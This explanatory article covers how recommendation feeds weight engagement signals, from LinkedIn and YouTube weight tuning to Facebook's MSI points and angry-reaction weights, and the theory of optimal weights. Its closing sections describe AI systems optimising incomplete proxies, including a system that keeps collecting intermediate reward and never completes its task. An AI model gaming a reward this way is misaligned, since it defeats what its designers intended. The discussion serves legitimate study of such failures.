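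In one example, the search began with ten settings spread across the range and seemed to be converging after five more. Another test then found a better region, and the search settled there by the thirtieth round. The software occasionally tries a random setting so that it doesn't settle on one that is only better than those near it. LinkedIn updated the model every hour and gave different members different weights, but kept each member's weights fixed between updates so that their feed stayed consistent when they refreshed it. The researchers reported that a setting the search found in 36 hours gave better trade-offs than the best one staff had found in seven days.

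Varela and Li had more trouble when they automated the choice of a single weight, the one on clicks. They wanted to maximise contributions (likes, comments and shares) while keeping clicks per feed load at the old model's level. With 31 candidate weights, the results for contributions were mostly noise, so they cut the candidates to 15 and widened the range. They then tried a second round of tests that focused on the most promising weights. But clicks could differ by 12% from one day to the next, and the software couldn't separate the effect of the weight from that of the day. Even with twice the planned traffic, the figures for contributions were too noisy to trust.

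A higher click weight raises clicks and lowers contributions, so the best permitted weight is the lowest one that keeps clicks at the old level. The tool therefore only has to match that level and can leave contributions out of the search. It tests ten weights in two days on 5% of LinkedIn's traffic, while the manual process could take five days and 10% of the traffic.

This saves a lot of work, but the tool now sets the weight without measuring what LinkedIn wanted to increase. It also keeps each new model's level of clicks the same as the previous model's, even if that level was a poor choice.

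Facebook was also an early user of these methods. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) describes a live test in which the company tuned a ranking system, including the part that gathers items for the ranking model. According to Meta's post on Explore, the whole system has hundreds of adjustable settings, and Bayesian optimisation sometimes takes more than a month. The alternative is to learn from past experiments how changes in offline results correspond to changes for real users, and then search for settings offline. That takes hours to set up instead of weeks, but works only if offline and live results are closely related.

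*ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that sets weights for secondary goals and updates them regularly, for instance every day. For a small fraction of requests, YouTube shows two randomly chosen candidate videos in prominent positions and records how viewers react. Choosing the videos at random avoids the bias in ordinary logs. To estimate the effect of a proposed set of weights, the tool works out which video in each pair would have scored higher under those weights, then averages the reactions to the winners. In 100 past A/B tests, these offline estimates for one metric had a correlation of 0.82 with the changes YouTube observed.

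Unlike LinkedIn's 2018 method, the tool looks for the smallest weights that do the job. It minimises

w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

on condition that every secondary metric stays at or above its guardrail. If a metric is already high enough, its weight is zero. A zero in this system doesn't mean that YouTube has stopped caring about the goal, and a large weight may just mean that some other change has pushed the metric down.

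Chang and colleagues tested the tool on a model they had deliberately altered to damage one secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with the automatic weight. The smaller drop was still almost three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes. The tool searches a grid of possible weights, and Chang and colleagues mention Bayesian optimisation as a possible improvement.

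Google has since given part of this work to language models. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Google Discover, the company's feed of recommended articles and videos. One copy of Google's Gemini model reads the results of earlier tests and proposes new weights, with a reason for each change. Another criticises the proposals and discards the weaker ones. Other software sets up the A/B tests and stores the results for the next round. Wu and colleagues claim that the process no longer needs human effort, but also say that a person must review each test before it starts.

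New weights in the main ranking stage raised two engagement metrics by 0.62% and 0.19% compared with Google's existing weights. Wu and colleagues don't say what these metrics measure. They also report no direct comparison with Bayesian optimisation, so it isn't clear how much the language models add. People still write the most important part of the instructions, the list of business metrics to improve.

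When software makes it easy to try many settings, the measured gain of the best one tends to be too high, because it is partly luck. If ten new settings are all exactly as good as the old one, and each test has a typical error of 0.2%, the highest-scoring one will appear to bring a gain of about 0.3% on average. A second test on different users would expose the overestimate.

### Adding surveys and quality ratings

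Companies have good commercial reasons to rank by predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people who got a mostly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. The normal feeds in such experiments also use many other signals, so the whole difference can't be attributed to engagement predictions.

Most platforms also include quality ratings in their formulas. A quality rating is a score for an item that doesn't depend on who is viewing it. It may come from paid raters, a model trained on their ratings, or a simple rule. Participants in the workshop often found that posts with high predicted engagement were lower in quality, especially posts about politics or health. A positive weight on quality therefore tends to reduce engagement at first.

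Ranking for quality may reduce engagement only at first. Facebook removed some of the quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

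If the companies had judged these changes on their first few weeks, Facebook would have dropped its quality terms and YouTube its demotion. Launch tests usually last one to two weeks, so they could easily lead to the wrong decision in such cases. The evidence for the later gains is weaker, since Cunningham and colleagues give no figures for their size.

A company could try to choose the weights that maximise retention directly, but workshop participants found no agreed way to estimate them. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, while ordinary usage data mixes the effect of the weights with differences between users. Some companies now fit models to long-term outcomes instead. The participants' rule of thumb was that reactions that take more time or effort are better signs that someone will return. They would give a long comment more weight than a short one, and would also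 favour bookmarking a post or following its author.

Companies also use surveys as a signal. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop asked users about individual items and trained models to predict everyone else's answers. Meta does this for Instagram's short videos, according to its *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*. Instagram ranks each video partly by predicting whether the viewer would choose "Interested" if asked about it. The inputs include the videos the viewer has saved and the creators whose videos they left within three seconds.

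Predictions of survey answers can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. A company that weights such predictions heavily is therefore relying mostly on what the model could infer from behaviour. Companies can also ask users to adjust the feed themselves. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes a feature called Tune Your Algorithm, which lets people name topics they want more or less of. But most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users touch any ranking controls other than following accounts.

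The wording of a survey question also affects the answers, so using a survey doesn't necessarily remove the company's own judgement. Participants had found that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" got significantly different answers. Many people also give almost everything a 4 or 5 out of 5, which is why one YouTube survey offered mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can try different wordings until they find a harmless-sounding question whose answers justify a demotion they already wanted.

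Companies can also use surveys to check their other weights. In 2022, Facebook added people's clicks on the X in the corner of a post to a model that predicts dislikes, then used those predictions in its ranking. The share of posts that users called worth their time rose 3.3% compared with the control group, and viral inflammatory content fell 8% to 10%.

Whether surveys help platforms keep users is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues say in a section heading that there is evidence they do, but they rely on private reports from several platforms and know of no clear public evidence. Each platform had at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, but other survey models did not. People who already like a platform may also give kinder answers, which could explain the correlation. To test whether surveys improve retention, a company would have to add the survey predictions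 to the ranking for a random group of users and follow them for months.

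## Facebook's reaction and comment weights, 2017 to 2020

Facebook doesn't publish its weights, but many of those it used between 2017 and 2020 are known because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress. Journalists began reporting on the documents in September 2021.

In 2016, Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its ranking counted each of them as five likes, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post article. In public, Facebook said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". People were posting and talking to each other less, and Facebook wanted to reverse this. Choosing an emoji takes one more step than tapping "like", so the company reasoned that the post must have made a stronger impression.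 The company also tended to put high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt, such as live video, which could have a weight of up to 600.

According to Nieman Lab (2021), one employee, playing devil's advocate, asked colleagues whether the weight of five would fill the feed with controversial posts instead of agreeable ones. A colleague replied that it was possible.

The angry reaction was also ambiguous. People could press it because they were glad a post had alerted them to an injustice, or because they wished they had never seen the post. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once told a user in a public comment that the angry face could express dislike. But when people used it that way, the ranking system counted it in favour of showing them similar posts.

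### How a comment came to be worth 30 likes

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave. In November, the News Feed team adopted a new goal, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). The team had little more than a month to decide how many points to give each kind of interaction.

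Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the change in January 2018. He said Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, and rank those higher. Zuckerberg cited research that passively consuming media was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. He didn't mention the drop in engagement. An employee in an internal training video justified the change by both an "ethical duty" to users and the risk that they would leave an app that was bad for them.

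The best account of how Facebook set the points is Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report based on an internal note from December 2017. The company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers depended more on who was interacting than on what they did. Many people put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

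Staff also analysed experiments in which some people's posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. They used the results to predict how many new posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. These were the final values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
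| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies, 5 or 30 depending on the type. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

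A significant comment from a stranger therefore still earned 9 points. The multiplier for strangers cut the points by 70%, but a significant comment was worth 30 times as much as a like. In the stated weights, the type of interaction mattered far more than the relationship, although the survey had suggested the opposite.

Both the survey and the experiments measured how feedback affects the people who give or receive it. That is a sensible way to learn how to encourage a friend to post more, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a third person will value seeing the post, and weaker still when the author is a newspaper or a political party. The points also ignored what a comment said, so a five-word insult could earn as much as a five-word message of sympathy. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told Metz that the research looked quite limited, since the note mentioned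 no questions about the content of posts or comments.

The points were part of a metric that Facebook arranged the feed to raise. Press reports often confuse this metric with the scoring formula. The formula's stated weight on a predicted comment may not have been exactly 30, but a team judged by the metric had a strong reason to favour posts that people would comment on.

Facebook says it tested three strengths of the new system before launch. In August 2018, its tests showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 note seen by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains. The two accounts may refer to different measures.

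In April 2018, Facebook staff found that the change was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September they had adopted a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased how often people visited.

### Publishers and political parties

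In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to a senior Facebook official that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had counted as significant, the comments alone would have earned 480,000 points before the multipliers for closeness. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

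Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic was 13% lower in the first half of 2018 than in the previous six months. Divisiveness doesn't seem to have guaranteed success, since Breitbart, a combative right-wing news site, lost 46% of its traffic over the same period, while ABC News lost 12%.

Facebook's staff investigated the complaint. A memo from November 2018 reported that links with more negative comments also got more clicks, both for BuzzFeed and for 13 other popular publishers and sites. This doesn't prove that the comments caused the clicks, since a provocative headline could attract both. But it meant that publishers could profit from provoking people, and the memo predicted that some would.

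Political parties made similar complaints when a Facebook team toured Europe. In the team's April 2019 report, one Polish party's social media managers estimated that their posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The team heard much the same from parties in Taiwan and India. Some extremist parties were pleased with the change, according to a Facebook employee quoted by Polskie Radio.

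Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own choices, so outside data is useful. For a Washington Post article reprinted by Stars and Stripes (2021), Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender studied the public posts of Poland's main parties. He found that negative posts were more likely to get a high number of shares after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before, which fits the parties' complaints. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before the new algorithm. Its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski covered only official pages, and said much of the fighting happened elsewhere.

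The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics in Spain rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. The clashes could account for much of that increase.

### Cutting the angry reaction from five to zero

Facebook first cut the weight of each of the five reactions in 2018, from five likes to four. Most of the evidence against the angry reaction came in 2019. Company data scientists found that it was much more common on low-quality political news, toxic political posts, and misinformation about politics and health. In April, Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions, but it is unclear from the documents where it used this or what effect it had.

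By July 2019, staff were circulating a proposal to count several reactions as one like or as nothing. They had found that "haha" and "wow" were also more frequent on toxic posts and misinformation. A later version kept "love" and "sad" at four likes each because they seemed safer. Adopting it would have required managers to accept that different emotions could have different weights. They dropped the plan at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". Equal weights still rewarded posts for making people angry, even though they seemed to avoid a judgement, as in the Denver dispute over police bullets.

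Early in 2020, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. Research had found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, even from friends. This undermined the original case for the weight, since people are unlikely to post more because of reactions they resent.

In September 2020, Facebook decided to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and the change took effect around 1 October. According to a planning document from July, the team had consulted communications staff on whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders. Facebook also raised the weight of "love" to two likes. Merrill and Oremus say it raised "sad" to two as well, but accounts differ on the weights of reactions other than angry and love.

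The table below applies these weights to two invented posts. A political post has 100 likes and 200 angry reactions, and a family photo has 500 likes and 50 loves. For simplicity, the table counts actual reactions, as the metric did, and leaves out comments and closeness.

| Period | Angry | Love | Political post | Family photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 1,100 | 750 |
| After the 2018 cut | 4 | 4 | 900 | 700 |
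| After the first cut of 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 400 | 575 |
| From about 1 October 2020 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 600 |

The photo overtakes the political post at the third step, while angry and love still have equal weights. In this example, the size of the reaction weights matters as much as the difference between them. A few long comments could reverse the order again, since each could be worth 30 points.

Facebook also cut the scores of posts that its systems judged harmful, often by half. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but the weights could produce scores as high as a billion, and a post with that score could lose half of it and still easily reach the top of the feed. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook capped the weight on live video at 60, a tenth of its earlier maximum.

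### Did Facebook favour anger?

Many readers came away believing that Facebook had singled out anger for a bonus. Headlines encouraged this, including The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* and The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that love, haha, wow and sad had all carried the same weight, and that the Washington Post had mentioned this but moved straight on to anger. The objection is correct. (Techdirt makes an error of its own when it says that the 2018 cut applied only to the angry reaction.)

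A second objection is that people clicked "angry" far less often than "love" or "like". In 2020, they clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for "like". *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait* (Wolfe, 2021) quotes a commentator who concluded that love was about 25 times as important as anger in deciding what people saw. When the two had equal weights, love contributed about 25 times as many points in total. If each counted five times as much as a like, angry reactions would have supplied under 2% of the combined points from all three at those click counts.

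But a total doesn't show the effective weight of angry reactions. Like user reports on X, they could be too rare to affect most posts and still determine where a few ranked. The finding that they were concentrated on toxic posts and misinformation makes this likely, although the reported documents don't include the figures needed to confirm it.

Wolfe also quotes the argument, which the Cato Institute has made too, that rarer reactions deserve more weight because they are a stronger sign of interest. Twitter's original rule favoured rarer actions by equalising average contributions. Applied to Facebook's 2020 counts, it would give love a weight of 5.7, close to the five that Facebook chose, but it would give anger a weight of 147. Rarity may indicate that a reaction is strong, but it doesn't show whether people want more of what provoked it. X now gives reports a large negative weight, and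 Facebook could have treated anger the same way.

Demoting posts for angry reactions would have had drawbacks too. Some Facebook employees pointed out that anger is a core human emotion and that posts that provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Wolfe gives the example of videos of police abuse. A weight of zero was a compromise, because an angry reaction no longer promoted a post but didn't demote it either.

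### What the changes caused

After Facebook cut the weight on anger to zero, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence. One document reported no effect on how active users were. These findings are the most direct evidence that the weight on anger had done harm, and they suggest that Facebook could have removed it earlier with little loss of activity.

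The reports don't give the sizes of these effects or explain how the data scientists measured them or for how long. In the same update, Facebook also raised the weight on love and stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments, each of which had counted as much as 15 likes. People had used comments such as "." to push posts up the feed, so no longer counting them could also have improved it. If the company compared users with and without the whole update, the result shows that the update helped, but not how much of the improvement came from changing the weight on anger.

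The evidence about reshares is somewhat better, because staff tested a specific part of the formula. This part of the 2018 system, called "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if Facebook predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. In early tests, weakening it for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The result also fits the staff's earlier finding that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

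Staff wanted to extend the change to other topics. According to an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to a test but wouldn't launch the change if it involved "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had been a proxy for well-being and closer friendships. By this point, Facebook also judged proposed fixes by it, so a change that made the feed healthier could be rejected because it reduced comments.

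The documents are better evidence of the weights, which come from planning notes and announcements, than of what Facebook as a company knew or why it acted as it did. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of the company's integrity staff explains that many of the documents are posts and comment threads from an internal message board where anyone could write about anything. The writers often had no part in the decisions they discussed, and because their names are redacted, readers can't tell who did. Outsiders have also seen only part of the record. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues report in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* that Haugen shared more than 1,300 documents, which Gizmodo has published selectively after expert review. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that Gizmodo withheld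 two parts of a series explaining the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information.

The effect on publishers and parties is plausible but harder to prove. Several parties in different countries independently described the same incentive, and Peretti described it from the publishing side, but none of them could compare their results with what would have happened under the old ranking. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and angry reactions were prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but cautioned that such content might have risen anyway. The reaction and comment weights also changed within a short period, which makes their effects hard to separate. An argument under a post earned far more points from comments than from angry reactions, so if Polish politicians did become more negative in response to the ranking, the 30 points for a comment may well have mattered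 more than the five for an angry reaction.

Facebook mostly responded to a broader charge, that it had divided society. In a memo on polarisation, it argued that division in the United States began decades before social media, and that research doesn't support the idea that social media is the primary cause. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, added that if it were, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook is popular. These points are reasonable, and none of the reported tests measured polarisation across a country. But a ranking change could make a feed angrier without being the main cause of a country's divisions.

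Facebook said that it continually updates the MSI formula, and that engaging with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Zuckerberg called it illogical to suggest that Facebook promotes anger for profit, since advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. Lars Backstrom, by then a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the company now thought the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

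## Which weights are best, and what people do in response

When Facebook's team chose its points for comments and reactions in 2017, it had surveys and experiments but no theory of what the best point values would be. Milli and colleagues have since developed one for a deliberately simple case, in which one user opens a feed with one item from each of two producers. On reflection, the user would value one item more than the other, and the platform has to decide which to show first.

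### What a prediction contains

For each item, the platform has a prediction of every reaction it tracks. The model splits each prediction into four parts:

prediction = value + bias + noise + producer's effort

Value is how much the user would value the item on reflection, and it is the same for every reaction. Bias is anything else about the item that makes a particular reaction more or less likely, such as a striking photo that draws clicks from people who then lose interest. Noise is the prediction error caused by limited data. Effort is whatever the producer does to get more of a reaction without improving the item, such as writing a misleading headline.

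In this model, a reaction's value-faithfulness is how much higher the prediction for that reaction is, on average, for the better item than for the other one, before any manipulation. A company could estimate it with a survey. If people like 30% of the posts they say they value and 10% of the others, likes have a value-faithfulness of 0.2.

Suppose first that producers make no effort to manipulate anything. The better item then has an expected lead in the score, but noise can overturn it. The weights that give the better item the best chance of ranking first are:

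best weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the noise

A small increase in a signal's weight extends the lead in proportion to the signal's value-faithfulness, and adds noise in proportion to the signal's current weight times its variance. At the best weights, every signal gives the same gain per unit of added noise, because otherwise the designer could do better by moving some weight from one signal to another.

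Take a click with a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.1, and a star rating with 0.6 for both. Dividing gives 2 for the click and 1 for the rating. The click therefore gets twice the weight, even though it is only a third as faithful. The model gives these results for different weights:

| Weight on click | Weight on rating | Chance that the better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 67% |
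| 0 | 1 | 71% |
| 1 | 3 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 76% |

Weighting the signals only by how faithfully they reflect value (1 to 3) does worse than weighting them equally. The rating is still the more useful signal. It beats the click when each is used alone, and in the best mix it supplies 60% of the better item's expected lead, despite having half the click's stated weight. The small gap between the last two rows is another case of Dawes's flat maximum.

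Predictions get less noisy as data accumulates. If four times as many people left ratings, the variance of the rating predictions might fall to 0.15, and the best weight on the rating would then be twice the weight on the click. The best weights can therefore change even if people's tastes and what they mean by each reaction stay the same. Milli and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it because it had far more data on viewing.

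The formula assumes that the errors in different predictions are independent, and it is exact only for two items. In simulations with more items, it matched the best weights when all the valued items had the same expected reactions, but not when those reactions varied between items, as they would in a real feed. Milli and colleagues suggest using the theory to narrow down which weights to test. For example, if one reaction is both more faithful and less noisy than another, it should probably have the higher weight.

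### Producers who chase the score

Now suppose that both producers want to rank first and can spend effort on getting more of each reaction. The cost grows with the square of the effort, and some reactions are more expensive to fake than others. Milli and colleagues call a reaction that is hard to fake "strategy-robust". Eventually the producers reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing course alone:

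effort on a signal = f × weight ÷ cost of faking

The factor f is the same for every signal. It measures how much a small increase in the score would improve a producer's chance of ranking first. If a rating costs four times as much to fake as a click, and clicks have twice the weight of ratings, both producers will put eight times as much effort into clicks as into ratings.

Because faking is equally hard for both producers, they do the same amount of it and the effects cancel out. The better item ranks first as often as it would without faking, so the best weights for users don't change. But the producers' effort is wasted, and either one would rank first less often if it stopped alone. Both would be better off with weights that reward faking less.

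The conflict between users and producers can be large. Suppose that ranking first is worth 1 to a producer, and that the effort of faking is 1 for clicks and 4 for ratings. With the weights that are best for users, each producer wastes effort worth about 0.10. The weights that are best for producers put about 40 times as much weight on ratings as on clicks. They reduce the waste to about 0.01, but they also reduce how often the better item ranks first, from 76% to 71% of the time.

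Users and producers both benefit from signals that more faithfully reflect what users value. Noise in the predictions always hurts users, but its effect on producers is mixed. Producers waste the most effort when noise is moderate. When predictions are very noisy, luck decides the ranking and effort is pointless, and when they are very precise, a little extra effort can't close the gap between items.

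The conclusion that manipulation doesn't hurt users is probably the least realistic part of the theory. If a clickbait site can fake clicks more easily than a careful newspaper can, their efforts won't cancel out, and the site will outrank the newspaper more often. The model also treats the quality of each item as fixed, but political parties and publishers told Facebook that its weights had changed what they produced. If so, users can be worse off even when the ranking is accurate.

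Creators can also leave. In *Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz describe two creators who share eight users, and each creator quits if fewer than four users see their work. Five users prefer the first creator, some only slightly, and three prefer the second. If the system shows everyone their favourite, the second creator quits after one round, and three users are left with a creator they like less. If it instead sends one nearly indifferent user to the second creator, both creators stay. Weights that are best for each user separately may therefore be worse for users as a group over time.

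### A test on Facebook links

Milli and colleagues tried their formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links that Facebook released to researchers. It includes every link that people shared publicly at least 100 times between 2017 and 2022, with counts of views and reactions broken down by age, gender and political leaning. Facebook added random errors to the counts to protect privacy, which made some of them negative. The test used only the links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a given month, which accounted for 90% of all link views in that month.

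The researchers had no survey of what users valued, so they built a measure from the love reaction. A love counts as 1, and every other reaction counts as much as its correlation with love. The value of a link is the sum of all its reactions, each multiplied by that number. They then compared three sets of weights:

| Weights | How they were set | Reactions with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's in 2017 | 1 for a like, 5 for each emoji | The five emojis equally |
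| Faithfulness only | Correlation with love | Love and like |
| User-optimal | Correlation with love ÷ variance of the noise | Love and wow |

They estimated the second and third sets from one month's data, used them to rank the next month's links, and averaged the results over the year. The user-optimal weights put more value at the top of the ranking than either alternative. Their advantage over the faithfulness-only weights is the more informative result, because those weights use the same correlations that define value and would have come first if the predictions had contained no noise.

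The top links under the user-optimal weights also included less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from better websites, according to a measure that combines several sets of expert ratings. Neither misinformation nor website quality was part of the definition of value.

That definition is the main weakness of the test. Someone may value a report about a famine without wanting to press "love", and a false but heart-warming story may collect many loves. Facebook hadn't chosen its weights to maximise anything like this measure, so it isn't surprising that they did worse on it. The noise that Facebook added for privacy may also have affected the result. It was more than twice as large for likes as for emojis, which could partly explain why likes dropped out of the top two once the formula took noise into account. Facebook has the exact counts and might arrive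 at different weights.

The test also re-ranked old links, in the same order for everyone and without using comments or shares. No user saw the new ranking, and no publisher could respond to it. The results therefore support the advice about noise but don't test the theory about producers. Milli and colleagues say that experiments on producers are difficult, partly because they can interfere with the tests a platform is running on users.

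### When something valued has no signal

In this model, the prediction of every reaction reflects the item's value. But people may also value things that no available signal reflects. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a similar problem in employment, where an employer can measure only part of the work.

Their main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus may make teachers work harder, but it may also lead them to spend less time on what the tests leave out. It can also encourage cheating. In a case reported in 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

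For a teacher who doesn't mind financial risk and would do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, the best bonus for each unit of basic skills is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂

B₁ is the value of a little more work on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more work on creative thinking. C₁₂ measures how much harder it gets to add work on one as the teacher does more of the other. C₂₂ measures how quickly it gets harder to add work on creative thinking as the teacher does more of it.

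Suppose that B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ are all 1. If the two kinds of teaching don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus is 1, the full value of the measured work. If they compete for the teacher's time and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If each makes the other easier and C₁₂ is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, because rewarding basic skills also encourages creative teaching. If the competition is strong enough, the formula gives a negative bonus, even though the measured work is valuable.

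Sometimes the best bonus for an easily measured part of a job is zero. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how carefully the builder attends to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without attention to detail, and each hour of effort can go to either speed or detail. Any bonus for speed would then draw all the effort away from detail, so the homeowner should pay a fixed amount. This works only if the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

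In a feed, the closest thing to a fixed wage is an order that doesn't depend on reactions, such as newest first. A milder option is to make reactions count for less, which works only if the scoring formula also contains something else, such as a quality rating or the age of the post. If it contains only reactions, halving every weight leaves the order unchanged.

### Optimising an incomplete proxy

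In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) apply similar reasoning to software. They assume that people care about several attributes of the world, that the proxy includes only some of them, and that limited resources force the system to trade one attribute off against another.

One of their examples is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers use revenue and engagement quality as a proxy for the true value.

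The table below follows this example from an invented starting point, a feed in date order with high diversity and well-being:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system improves the feed at first because revenue and engagement quality started low. By the third row, the whole gain has disappeared, although the proxy has more than doubled. A company that tracked only the proxy would see steady progress from the first row to the last.

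The damage stops at the last row because cutting diversity below zero would free no more attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when a missing attribute can keep falling, the true value will eventually drop below any level, no matter which attributes the designer left out. As long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

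The theorem needs several conditions:

- More of any attribute is always better, and always uses up more of the limited resources.
- The system optimises the same incomplete proxy indefinitely and gets as close as possible to the highest score.
- Pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

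The third condition holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to both value and resource use, each unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. The first few extra minutes of viewing might be worth a lot, but the hundredth might be worth almost nothing and still take time away from something else.

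These are strong assumptions for a real feed. If the community becomes miserable enough, people leave and revenue falls, so a proxy based on revenue reflects well-being to some extent. Companies also change their proxies, as YouTube and Facebook did. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about leaving a proxy unchanged for too long than as a forecast.

### When the losses stay small

Giving an attribute the wrong weight can do much less damage than leaving it out. If the proxy in the example covered all four attributes but counted revenue double, the true value would end at 18.9, close to the maximum of 20. Leaving out well-being alone would give 17.3, and leaving out both well-being and diversity gives the 14.1 in the table.

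Even a small error in a proxy can be harmful, though. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines systems that plan over many steps and get some reward for an intermediate goal that matters only as a means to the final one. In its main example, reaching the final goal brings a large reward followed by a very long wait. A system that stays at the intermediate goal can collect an average of a twentieth of that reward per step, which adds up to more than it would get by finishing the task. The proxy is only slightly wrong, but the system that maximises it never does what its designers wanted.

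One way to avoid the losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to keep the system from changing the attributes that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. The guardrails that companies use in A/B tests are a partial version of this, but a guardrail needs a metric, and community well-being may not have one.

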